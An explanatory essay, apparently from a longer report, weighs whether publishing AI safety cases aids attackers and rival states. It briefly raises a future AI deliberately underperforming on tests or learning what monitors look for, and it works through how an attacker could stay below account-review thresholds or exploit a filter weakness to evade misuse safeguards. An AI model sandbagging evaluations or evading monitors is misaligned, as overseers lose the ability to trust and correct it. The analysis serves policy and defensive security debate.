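# Whether publishing AI safety cases helps attackers and rival states

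## What a safety case contains and who might misuse it

A safety case is a document in which the makers or operators of a system set out their evidence and reasons for thinking it safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers, hospitals and other users of dangerous machinery adopted it later. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and some developers have proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, where the possible harms can include a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Publishing a safety case lets outsiders check whether the argument holds, but it also describes the safeguards to people who want to get around them.

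### Safety cases, risk reports and system cards

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. The paper's example is a yearly chance below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments are the reasons to believe the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports those arguments. The scope specifies the conditions under which the safety case applies, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is presumed unsafe until the argument is convincing. A list of passed tests is not a safety case on its own, because the developer must also explain why passing them means the system is safe.

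Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, think AI safety cases fall short of those in their own field. Engineers build a case from the first design decisions through to the system's retirement, whereas AI researchers mostly argue from tests around the time of release. They point out that aircraft are safe because of choices engineers made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. A case that met this standard would have to describe much more of how the developer trained the model. It would probably convince more people, but it would also be more useful to a competitor. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It planned to publish partial sketches where it could.

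A risk report is a developer's periodic document on the risks of its models and the measures against them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an early example by staff of the AI company Anthropic, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) avoided the term "safety case" because they were giving their own assessment of the level of risk, not arguing that it lay below a level fixed in advance. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Each report covers all of the company's public models and some that it runs only internally, and ends with a judgment on whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

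A system card, which some companies call a model card, accompanies a model's release and mainly gives the results of the developer's tests. The wider safety argument is usually in a separate document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behavior as low and refers readers to the company's August risk report for the reasons.

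At the end of 2026, system cards are the most common form of published safety documentation, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all issue them. Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026 are the closest to a published safety case, and the policy behind them was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable document from another leading developer.

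### An invented example

Suppose a company offers a chat model to the public and wants to show that it will not help a novice make a biological weapon. A novice here is someone with roughly an undergraduate science education. The company relies on three safeguards:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to turn down dangerous requests.
- A filter, which is a separate program, reads every question and answer and blocks the dangerous ones.
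- Account checks tie each account to a verified person, and staff review any account that trips the filter repeatedly.

This combination is common. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey, includes training methods, monitoring and access control among the five current practices it covers. All members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, had outlined measures against misuse by mid-2025, according to its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025).

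The company's testers send the model 1,000 disguised dangerous requests. Refusal training and the filter together stop 970 of them, and the other 30 get useful answers, so the company reports a miss rate of 3%.

The document has six parts. One of them, the threat model, describes who might do harm and how. Here the threat is one person working alone who needs good answers to dozens of questions over several weeks. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) makes much the same assumption about non-experts.

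The capability results come next and show what the model can do with its safeguards off. In the example, novices plan far better with the bare model than with a search engine, so the company cannot argue that the model is too weak to matter. Real evaluations have moved toward the same result. In a two-day planning exercise described in Anthropic's February report, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, against 25% for people with only the internet, though every participant made critical errors. By September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

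The company then describes the three safeguards and reports the test results, including the 3% figure and how the testers arrived at it. Next it lists known weaknesses: the filter does worse in one kind of conversation than in others, and staff take up to two days to review a flagged account. Real disclosures of this kind can be embarrassing. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had not covered some contractors' use of its models for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated this gap as the most serious matter in the report.

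The last part is the reasoning that joins the others into an argument about the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, then lists four ways it could be wrong. The argument in the example is shorter. If every request had an independent 3% chance of success, a user would need about 33 tries for each useful answer. Forty answers would take some 1,300 requests, nearly all of them blocked, and staff would close the account long before the user had all forty.

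The weak step is the assumption of independence. Suppose the 30 successful requests all shared one disguise. Someone who found it would get through almost every time, and staff would never see the string of blocked requests that should have alerted them. The same 3% could therefore reflect a minor fault or a complete failure, and a reader would need the details of the 30 requests to know which. Anthropic shares this concern, and in its February report it gives priority to "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a whole range of dangerous questions, and offers up to $45,000 for each new one.

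### Four readers

The critic, who may be an academic, a journalist, a regulator or a professional evaluator, reads to find out whether the argument is sound. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is based on the internal version of the August report. Other critics have only the public text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews system cards as they appear, and in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) he complains in one heading that "we are being gaslit" about the company's treatment of automated research.

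Three other readers are adversaries. The criminal (here including the terrorist) wants the weapon. The rival developer wants a better or cheaper product. The rival state wants to catch up in AI, may also want the weapon, and can pay for attempts that no criminal could afford. All three have counterparts in documented misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted over eight months, including biological misuse and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The news outlet WDBO reported that the people behind the misuse ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups.

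The table sets out what each reader would learn from each part of the example.

| Part | Critic | Criminal | Rival developer | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model: a lone novice who needs weeks of help | Whether the company overlooked a danger, such as a trained team | Which kinds of attack experts fear most | Which dangers to test its own model for | Which dangers the company watches less closely |
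| Capability results: the bare model helps novices plan | Whether the tests resemble real work | That this model is worth the trouble of breaking | How its own model compares | How far ahead the company is, and whether the model is worth stealing |
| Safeguards: refusal training, filter, account checks | Whether one failure would bring down the others | How many barriers there are, and of what kind | A design to copy | A design to copy, and which barriers a stolen model would lack |
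| Test results: a 3% miss rate | Whether the testers tried hard enough | Roughly how many tries a success takes | A figure to match at lower cost | What an automated search for gaps would cost |
| Known weaknesses: one kind of conversation, slow reviews | Whether the company is candid and makes repairs | Where to start, and how long an account may last | Which faults its own filter may share | Where to start, with more staff and money |
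| Remaining risk: forty answers would take too many tries | The false step about independence | Which pattern of use the company expects, and so which to avoid | How much risk a competitor accepts | Which attackers the company does not claim to stop |

The critic gains something from every row, but the adversaries do not gain equally. A criminal has little use for the company's tolerance of risk but a lot of use for its list of weaknesses, while nearly the opposite is true of a rival developer. The state's entries depend on whether it can obtain the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. With them, it could run the model on its own computers without the company's filter and account checks. Anthropic's February report contains a real counterpart to the bottom right-hand entry. The company expects its security to stop most thieves of model weights, but excludes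 sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

### Information hazards

The danger in the last three columns is usually called an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information. If the company's true miss rate were 10%, the published 3% could do serious harm by wrongly reassuring people, but that would not be an information hazard, and secrecy would make the harm worse.

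Four of Bostrom's types matter for safety cases.

A data hazard is specific information that could cause harm if released, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In the example, it is the text of the 30 requests that got through and the answers to them. These are part of the test results, and a criminal could use them without understanding them.

An idea hazard is a general idea that may be enough for a capable person to work out the rest without such detail. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. A single sentence under known weaknesses that named the kind of disguise most of the 30 requests shared would be an idea hazard. The capability results are a milder one, since they confirm that the bare model can help.

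Attention hazards arise even when every fact is already public. Bostrom argues that someone who intends harm must search through many possible methods, and that defenders shorten the search when they discuss their greatest vulnerabilities. The threat model in a safety case carries this hazard. A ranked list of the attacks that most worry the company's biologists might contain only public information, but a reader could still use it to decide which methods to look into first.

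The template hazard is the least obvious. Bostrom uses the term for knowledge that people pass on by example, such as a firm's processes or organization, which a competitor can imitate. He adds that a bad example can also do harm. A rival developer or state could use the description of the safeguards to copy the arrangement of training, filter and account checks. The reasoning about remaining risk could set a bad example if a careless company borrowed the argument about forty answers without testing whether its own misses were independent.

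Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect. An enemy hazard strengthens someone who threatens us, and a competitiveness hazard strengthens a competitor, who may not wish us any harm. A developer that withholds its filter design may be worried about either, but the public has a much stronger interest in preventing the first. These categories are not enough to decide what to publish, because Bostrom only cataloged the ways information can do harm and declined to weigh them against its benefits. He also warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the secret is valuable.

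### Two senses of security through obscurity

Security through obscurity means keeping a system safe by relying on attackers not knowing how it works. People use the phrase in two senses, and much of the dispute over publication comes from confusing them.

In the first sense, secrecy is the only protection. If the company's filter only searched for a fixed list of words, anyone who had the list could get past the filter by avoiding those words.

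In the second sense, secrecy is one of several layers of protection. Here the filter does not depend on secrecy, because it blocks most dangerous requests even from people who know how it works. The company still withholds the 30 successful requests, which slows attackers down because they have to find their own.

The miss rate can show which sense applies. Suppose the whole document became public and attackers had a month to study it. A rise in the miss rate from 3% to 5% would mean that secrecy had been one layer of protection. A rise to 90% would mean that the protection had depended almost entirely on secrecy, and that the original 3% reflected the testers' ignorance more than the strength of the filter.

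Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. This rules out secrecy in the first sense, but a company with a sound filter can follow the principle without publishing a list of the filter's failures. However, a company may sincerely but wrongly believe that secrecy is only one of its layers of protection, and a reader who never sees the failures can't easily check.

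A single set of defenses can include some that work even when attackers know about them and others that depend on secrecy. In October 2024 Anthropic published an outline of the protections it was planning, with four layers against misuse and a long list of measures against theft. Most of the measures against theft, such as requiring several people to authorize access to the model weights, would still work against an intruder who had read the list. One of them was to plant decoys, including fake model weights, on the company's systems. A decoy works only if an intruder cannot tell it from the real thing, so the company must keep secret which files are fake. Anthropic could still announce that it would use decoys, because an intruder who knows that some files are fake does not know which ones.

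## The case for withholding: safeguards that work only while attackers do not know them

The case for withholding rests on a comparison with catching swindlers. Its fullest direct statement is *The Operational Security Failure in Anthropic's RSP v3*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about the policy that commits Anthropic to regular risk reports. The author spent five years trying to catch malvertisers, who use online advertising to spread scams and malicious software. Nobody in that job, the author writes, would tell malvertisers how the team had caught them, when it escalated a case or how it shut them down. In the author's view, a risk report reveals all of this. The author calls the arrangement "a subscription service" because a new report appears every three to six months.

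The author would stop publishing security protocols and share them only with vetted organizations under enforceable confidentiality agreements. The author worries even about the private version of a risk report, because outside reviewers see nearly all of it and every Anthropic employee with regular clearance sees the whole. The author admits that this much secrecy conflicts with public accountability and doubts that anyone can fully resolve it. The author fears a future AI system more than any other adversary, but most of the reasoning applies equally to criminals and rival states.

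### Why banks hide their fraud detectors

This position seems to conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle, which the author accepts for cryptography because the mathematics protects a message even from people who know the method. Unlike a cipher, the filter in the invented example has no key. It is a statistical model trained on examples of dangerous and harmless requests, and it blocks any new request that scores above a cutoff. Some dangerous requests will always score below the cutoff, and someone who understands the filter can find them faster. The author therefore groups AI security with fraud detection, counterintelligence and malware defense, which all depend on the defender knowing things that the attacker doesn't.

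Two statisticians made the same argument about fraud detection. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, wrote that it "does not make sense" to describe detection techniques in great detail in public, because criminals would learn how to evade them. In their example, a detector correctly classifies 99% of honest transactions and 99% of fraudulent ones, and one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a million transactions it flags 990 of the 1,000 frauds, along with 9,990 honest purchases, so only about 9% of its flags are right. Investigating every flag is expensive and annoys honest customers, so a bank lets some fraud through. A criminal who knows the bank's threshold for investigating can stay just below it. An AI developer is under the same pressure to let some misuse through, because nearly all of its users are harmless too.

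Criminals can also learn this without reading anything. In a comment that accompanied the review, Foster Provost of New York University pointed out that a detector starts to become less effective as soon as a company uses it. When criminals realized that heavy spending on a new account looked suspicious, they began to hold back at first and even to pay their first bills. When phone companies learned to recognize the places from which gangs sold stolen calls, the gangs moved their business into vans and drove around the city. Attackers can similarly probe a public chat model by sending it requests and seeing which ones it refuses. Secrecy then delays attackers, and experiments on real safeguards are needed to find out for how long.

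Withholding a safeguard's details may protect it for longer against some attackers than others. Bolton and Hand note that new criminals constantly enter the field and many don't know which methods caught their predecessors, so old detectors still catch people long after professionals have adapted. A published description could teach newcomers what they would otherwise have learned by getting caught. This matters for a safety case in which the main threat is a lone novice.

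The fraud industry, however, was never as secretive as the comparison implies. Provost observed that HNC Software, to his knowledge the most commercially successful vendor of fraud detectors, had described its system in a 1998 US patent. The patent included an extensive list of the variables the system computed from a customer's past activity. A search for fraud-detection patents turned up 80. Banks kept buying the product, presumably because a patent from 1998 could not reveal the cutoffs a bank was using in 2002. This example supports keeping a safeguard's current settings private, but gives little support to hiding its design.

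Secrecy also made research harder. Bolton and Hand complained that researchers could hardly exchange ideas, that companies did not release their data, and that censored results were difficult to assess. A bank can tolerate this because it finds out fairly soon whether its detector works, when customers report purchases they never made. An AI developer might get no such reports. If its filter fails to stop someone who is planning a biological weapon, the first sign of failure could be the attack itself. The developer therefore needs outside critics more than a bank does, which seriously weakens the analogy.

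Even where the comparison holds, it applies only to the parts of a safety case that describe the workings of the filter and the rules for reviewing accounts, since both are meant to detect misuse. It does not apply to how much risk the company accepts, what the model can do without safeguards, or whether the overall argument is valid.

### Thresholds and known weaknesses

The post's author objects in particular to published thresholds. Anthropic's policy, for example, names a level of capability at which a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The author argues that someone who knows the threshold can stay just below it, but grants that Anthropic must have finer thresholds that it does not publish.

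That concession matters because "threshold" can mean two different things. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is the capability level at which the company must treat a model as more dangerous. Knowing it doesn't help criminals, who can't control how capable the model is. It could help a future AI that deliberately did badly on tests, which is the case the author has in mind. Publishing it also lets the public check whether the company follows its own rules. The other kind is an operating threshold, such as the number of blocked requests that leads staff to look at an account, and an attacker who knew it could stay below it.

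The invented example shows how much an attacker could gain from knowing an operating threshold. Suppose staff review an account after its tenth blocked request. An attacker who knows this can abandon each account after nine. If every request has an independent 3% chance of success, each account yields about 0.28 useful answers on average before its ninth block, so forty answers would take about 144 accounts. None of those accounts would come up for review. The attacker would still need 144 verified identities, so the account checks would remain a serious obstacle.

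Suppose the attacker also learns one entry from the list of known weaknesses, which names the kind of conversation in which the filter does worst, and that half of all dangerous requests get through there. The attacker would then get an average of nine useful answers for every nine blocked requests, and would need about five accounts. Knowing the threshold had already helped the attacker avoid the staff, and learning this weakness would remove most of the remaining difficulty.

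Hardly anyone disputes that companies should withhold the details of specific, working attacks. *On closed-door AI safety research* accuses AI companies of keeping too much safety work to themselves, but still says they should not release details of successful jailbreaks on sufficiently capable public models. It objects to safety findings that companies might hold back for commercial advantage, or because a problem without a solution looks bad. A known weakness can be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing, so it is hard for an outsider to judge why a company left it out of a published safety case.

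Companies do repair weaknesses when outsiders find them, which is the usual reply to this argument, but outsiders don't always need a public document to find them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers access to non-public versions of their filters. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide requests in ciphers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. In both examples the company let the testers in, so the evidence is that private review can work when a company wants it.

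### Irreversible publication

A company cannot take back a passage once it has published it. Copies remain in archives, and a rival state could return to them years later with better tools. If the passage helps someone cause a pandemic, nobody can repair that harm either. When a company is unsure whether to publish, it is often sensible to wait, because it can still publish the passage later.

The post's author rejects the option of publishing while models are fairly safe and stopping when they become too dangerous. The author likens it to Russian roulette, because it assumes that the company will recognize the danger in time, and the company would have to make that bet again with every new report.

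Waiting is easier to reverse than publishing, but its worst outcome is just as permanent. If no outsider sees the test results in the invented example, the company may never notice its mistake about independence. It would then keep selling the model, which could lead to the same pandemic. Bostrom wrote in his paper on information hazards that the dangers of ignorance are often greater than those of knowledge.

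A company cannot retract anything it publishes in a safety case, but this matters only if the information is dangerous to begin with. A statement of how much risk the company accepts would not help a criminal. This argument for withholding is strongest for facts that no repair can change. The 30 successful requests lose much of their value once the company has retrained its filter, but the finding that the model without safeguards helps novices plan an attack remains true for anyone who steals the weights.

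### The unilateralist's curse

Often several parties, not just one company, know the same thing, and any of them could publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such groups publish too much even if every member wants only the common good. Each member estimates whether publication would help, and the estimates differ by chance, so the most optimistic member in effect decides for everyone. If four members think publication would be harmful and the fifth thinks it would be useful, the fifth publishes.

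Their model is simple. Let *p* be the chance that one party mistakes a harmful publication for a beneficial one. If *N* parties judge independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, each party's estimate is off by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, and a party publishes if its estimate is positive. A single party then publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party publishes is about 50% with four parties, 58% with five and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The problem is worse when the other parties cannot undo the mistake.

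One of the paper's examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how it worked, and all four kept it secret. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it, because they believed secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this did more harm than good.

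They recommend that anyone in this position be slower to act alone. In a version of the model where publications are initially as likely to be good as bad, a party that knows three others could also publish should do so only if its estimate of the publication's value exceeds 1, rather than 0. Alternatively, the parties can pool what they know or vote. AI companies might be able to do this under an existing agreement. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, signing an agreement drafted by the Frontier Model Forum.

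The unilateralist's curse applies to only part of a safety case, because it requires several parties with the same information, and most of what a company writes about its own tests is known only to the company, its reviewers and perhaps a leaker. The curse is a better reason to withhold weaknesses that many companies share. If five developers use similar filters and all discover that the same way of disguising a request defeats them, one safety case that describes it exposes all five. The model also assumes that the parties make independent mistakes, and companies that consult the same experts probably don't.

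The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one member of a group can block publication, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If publishing would be worth +1 and five reviewers each hold a veto, the chance that at least one wrongly objects is also 58%. Something like this may already happen inside companies. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a *Financial Times* report of April 2025 that researchers at Google DeepMind had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. A safety case that needs approval from lawyers, security staff and the press office may well be published with too little in it.

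History also partly counts against the recommendation. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be more memorable, and that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly offset this. By that reasoning, the curse should be a greater concern for independent researchers, who can win a reputation by publishing a jailbreak, than for companies, which already have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

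### What a series of reports gives away

A report that is harmless on its own may still help someone who has read earlier ones. Suppose the invented company says in February that its filter does worse in one kind of conversation, which it doesn't name. In August it says that extra training on translated questions has cut the miss rate from 3% to 2%. A reader of both reports can guess that translation was the weakness. The company has improved its own filter, but a competitor that copied the design in the spring may still have the fault.

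American lawyers call this the mosaic theory, and government agencies use it to refuse requests for records. A Department of Justice summary of court decisions describes one case about the medical care of members of Congress. The court reasoned that even the fact that a doctor had prescribed a certain drug could be "the missing link" for someone who already knew a little about a patient's health.

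The mosaic theory is hard to fault as a description of how intelligence analysts work. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls it uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. David Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, judged it "essentially valid" but objected that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could falsify and that invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine such claims more closely.

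His criticism applies equally to safety cases. The accumulation argument is one of the few that could justify withholding an entire document, since any sentence might be the missing piece, but it would equally justify withholding product announcements and job advertisements. A reviewer can test the argument only if the company can say which earlier passage the new one would complete, as in the example of the translated questions. Critics also need the whole series of reports, because they have to compare one with the next to see whether a company fixed a fault it had admitted or quietly relaxed a standard.

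Published text may also become training data for later models, which could then learn how their developers test and monitor them. This worry also applies to the whole document, but developers can filter such documents out. The post's author doubts that developers would coordinate well enough to do so, though each can at least filter its own training data.

### A more moderate version

Charnock and colleagues accept much of the reasoning about detection but do not want to hide whole reports. Their paper covers models that AI companies use internally for their own research, and it distinguishes alignment practices from safeguards. Alignment practices shape how a model behaves, for instance by training it on a set of written principles. Safeguards catch particular violations by hostile users or misaligned models. They argue that describing alignment practices will generally not reveal a specific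 vulnerability, but that details of a monitoring system, the company's tests of it, or the company's protections against theft might. They would publish a summary or redacted text and give the rest to regulators and trusted reviewers.

Another argument for withholding is that publication could make the underlying work worse. A company that must publish whatever it finds may choose not to look very hard for problems. Bostrom cites some evidence of this effect from another field, a study which found that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after it began to publish detailed transcripts. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidential review reduces this pressure but does not remove it, because a regulator may also dislike what it reads.

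Charnock and colleagues' paper and the forum post conflict most directly over monitoring. The paper lists four disclosures that companies should make first, because the benefits are large and the risks small. One is to say which worrying model behaviors the company monitors and how it plans to respond, which is close to what the post's author would never tell a malvertiser. Part of the conflict is over how much detail to publish, since a company can announce that it watches for attempts to switch off its monitoring without saying how many attempts raise an alarm. The post's author would object even to the announcement, because a future AI could learn from it what people are looking for. A human criminal would learn very little, since anyone who attacks a monitored system expects the owner to notice if the monitoring stops.

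## The case for publishing: security that does not depend on secrecy

The rule that security should not depend on secrecy began as advice to the French army. According to the LessWrong post, the rule holds for ciphers but not for AI safeguards, because a filter has no equivalent of a cipher's secret key. Supporters of publication think it applies to both. They argue that a company that expects attackers to learn its methods will build stronger safeguards, and that outsiders who can read about those safeguards will find faults the company missed.

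### From codebooks to computers

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a military cipher. The best known is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The system meant the tables, dictionaries and machines an officer needed to use the cipher, not the key. The French army relied on a code dictionary, and if many officers carried copies, the enemy might capture one in any engagement. Kerckhoffs complained that this risk practically restricted ciphers to commanders in chief. The key had to be easy to change and short enough to remember without notes.

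Kerckhoffs wanted the War Ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone, and neighboring countries could copy. He thought that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes that reveal keys. He asked only for a cipher that nobody could break in practice, not for mathematical certainty, which he considered impossible under these conditions.

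The American mathematician Claude Shannon turned the requirement into an assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949): "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected readers to object that a codebreaker often doesn't know the system, and he gave two answers. The first was that anything the enemy doesn't know can count as part of the key. If the sender might have used any of three kinds of cipher, the choice among them becomes a very small part of the key, because hiding it only about triples the number of possibilities. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, yet Shannon estimated that about 30 letters of intercepted English usually allow only one solution. His second answer was that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will eventually discover the system.

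Computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1970s. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles because nobody had a complete method for building large systems without flaws. Under one of these, open design, a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, rather than on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check that it is good enough for them. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. The passage was still in use in 2017, when Levchenko reprinted it in *Principles* for a university course in computer security.

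The point about wide distribution does not apply well to an AI filter, because a company can run the filter on its own servers and send users only the results. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted in a footnote that people used to military security agreed that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but some of them would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy makes an attack harder and more likely to be detected. This argument is close to the modern case for withholding, and Saltzer and Schroeder did not rebut it in the footnote.

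In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, Bellovin and Bush (2002) extended the argument from designs to flaws, claiming that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. They argued that word of a flaw spreads quickly among hackers, some of whom gain status by revealing what they know, while defenders who keep quiet prevent other defenders from looking for a solution. Their example is a weakness in the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, which attackers knew about long before most defenders did. They still supported giving the manufacturer a short private warning before publication. The paper was a four-page draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and it expired without becoming a standard.

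Bellovin and Bush's claim is stronger than Kerckhoffs's principle, which a company can follow without publishing its filter's failures. Publishing the failures makes sense only if defenders can fix them before attackers use them, and whether defenders can do that is a separate factual question.

### A small secret that is easy to replace

None of this rules out secrets. In a letter to *Risks Digest 25.65* (2009), Bellovin complained that many people on both sides misunderstand Kerckhoffs, who required a system to stay secure after the enemy obtained it but did not advocate publishing it. Bellovin is right about the requirement, but Kerckhoffs's plans for the military schools suggest that he favored openness more than Bellovin allows. *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes Bellovin as saying that a former official at the US National Security Agency (NSA) told him its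 computer security center assumed that the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin. Once a designer has planned for that, Bellovin wrote, there is nothing wrong with keeping the device secret as an extra hurdle.

In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2002) argues that anything that must stay secret for a system to be secure should be treated as part of its key. A system with many such secrets is fragile, because losing any one of them may be enough to break it. A good cipher needs only one secret, its key. Airline security depends on dozens, including the screening rules, the design of the cockpit door and the settings of the bomb detectors, and different groups of people know each one. Schneier concluded that airline security is inherently fragile, not that airlines should publish everything.

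A key is small, and its owner can replace it in moments with an unrelated one. The odds of guessing it are also known, as the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in a comment on CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a post by the security researcher Gene Spafford. Each guess at a key of 128 random bits has one chance in about 3.4 × 10^38 of being right, but nobody can put a number on the chance that an attacker will work out a secret design. A safety case has to estimate the remaining risk, and a company can't justify an estimate that depends on a secret of unknown strength.

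### What would be the key in an AI safeguard?

By Schneier's test, the invented company's key has several parts, the most obvious being the filter's weights. They have to stay secret because a criminal who stole them could run the filter at home and try millions of disguises without risking an account review. The company couldn't fully replace stolen weights. Training a new filter would take much longer than changing a password, and if the company used mostly the same training examples, the new filter would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the criminal could keep practicing on the stolen one.

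The threshold for reviewing an account is easy to change but also easy to guess. If the company could sensibly set it anywhere from 3 to 30 blocked requests, there would be 28 possible values, equivalent to a key of less than five bits. An attacker who did not know the value could avoid review by abandoning every account after two blocked requests. If each request still had an independent 3% chance of success, the attacker would need about 647 accounts to get forty useful answers, compared with 144 for an attacker who knew that the threshold was ten. Keeping the threshold secret would therefore make the attacker use about four and a half times as many accounts, which is useful but far weaker protection than a cipher key gives.

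The company could do better by drawing a separate random threshold for each account. This part of the safeguard would then satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because the company could publish the whole rule, including the range, and keep only the individual draws secret. A cautious attacker would still need 647 accounts. An attacker who reached nine blocked requests on every account would face a review on about a quarter of them, because 7 of the 28 possible thresholds are nine or lower. A leak of one account's threshold would reveal nothing about the others.

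The company can and should replace the 1,000 test requests, because a filter trained on the old ones could score well without being any better. But new requests do not remove the weakness that the 30 successful ones revealed. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that the vulnerability in a system is the flaw itself, not the specific attack that someone happened to find. If the 30 requests all share one disguise, the secret that matters is the disguise, and a criminal may discover it without seeing the list.

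Even a replaceable secret protects less than it seems to. Kerckhoffs considered the freedom to change keys essential, but called it a "deceptive" advantage that an army should not count on during a long campaign. An enemy that has worked out a key can instantly read every later dispatch that uses it, possibly for some time. An AI company is in a worse position. It will retrain its filter only after it learns of the leak, and it cannot take back the answers a criminal has already received. Its biggest secret, the model's weights, can hardly be replaced, because a stolen model goes on working.

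Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports publishing the filter's general design and the rule for reviewing accounts, provided the company built them to withstand publication. The principle gives no reason to publish the filter's weights, the individual thresholds or the disguise.

### What computer security learned from openness

Hall, Mundahl and Park of New York University ask what people who work on AI can learn from decades of argument about openness in computer security. They begin by conceding that hiding a system helps to protect it, an idea they call "in a technical sense *correct*". If a company builds the best defenses it can and keeps them secret, attackers may have a harder time because they first have to work out how the defenses function.

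They still refuse to rely on obscurity, for two reasons. It is risky as a main protection and may give a system's owner a false sense of security. It also gradually weakens designs, because people who cannot see a system are less able to report its flaws, and other designers don't learn from its mistakes.

A company that uses secrecy as only one of several layers of defense can accept the warning about false security and still publish nothing. Only the argument about side effects gives such a company a reason to publish, so the dispute over safety cases depends mostly on how large those effects are. The evidence comes from long experience rather than measurement. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that much of the security community's approach survives as folklore, with few written records.

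NIST, the American standards agency, chooses cryptographic methods through competitions in which every entrant must publish a full description. One candidate, SIKE, was meant to protect data from future quantum computers. Before NIST had made it a standard, researchers who broke a related protocol pointed out that their attack also worked on SIKE. Hall and colleagues use the episode to show why designers should state their assumptions, because when one turns out to be false, everyone can see which other designs depend on it. Likewise, if a safety case openly assumes that failures are independent, critics can see that it depends on that assumption if it turns out to be false.

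The main case study is anonymization. For years, companies and governments removed names from personal records and treated the rest as safe to share. Census data, Netflix viewing histories and student records appeared online in this form. Some experts had doubts, but practice changed only after researchers identified real people in the data. Latanya Sweeney, for example, identified people in American medical records from their date of birth, gender and zip code.

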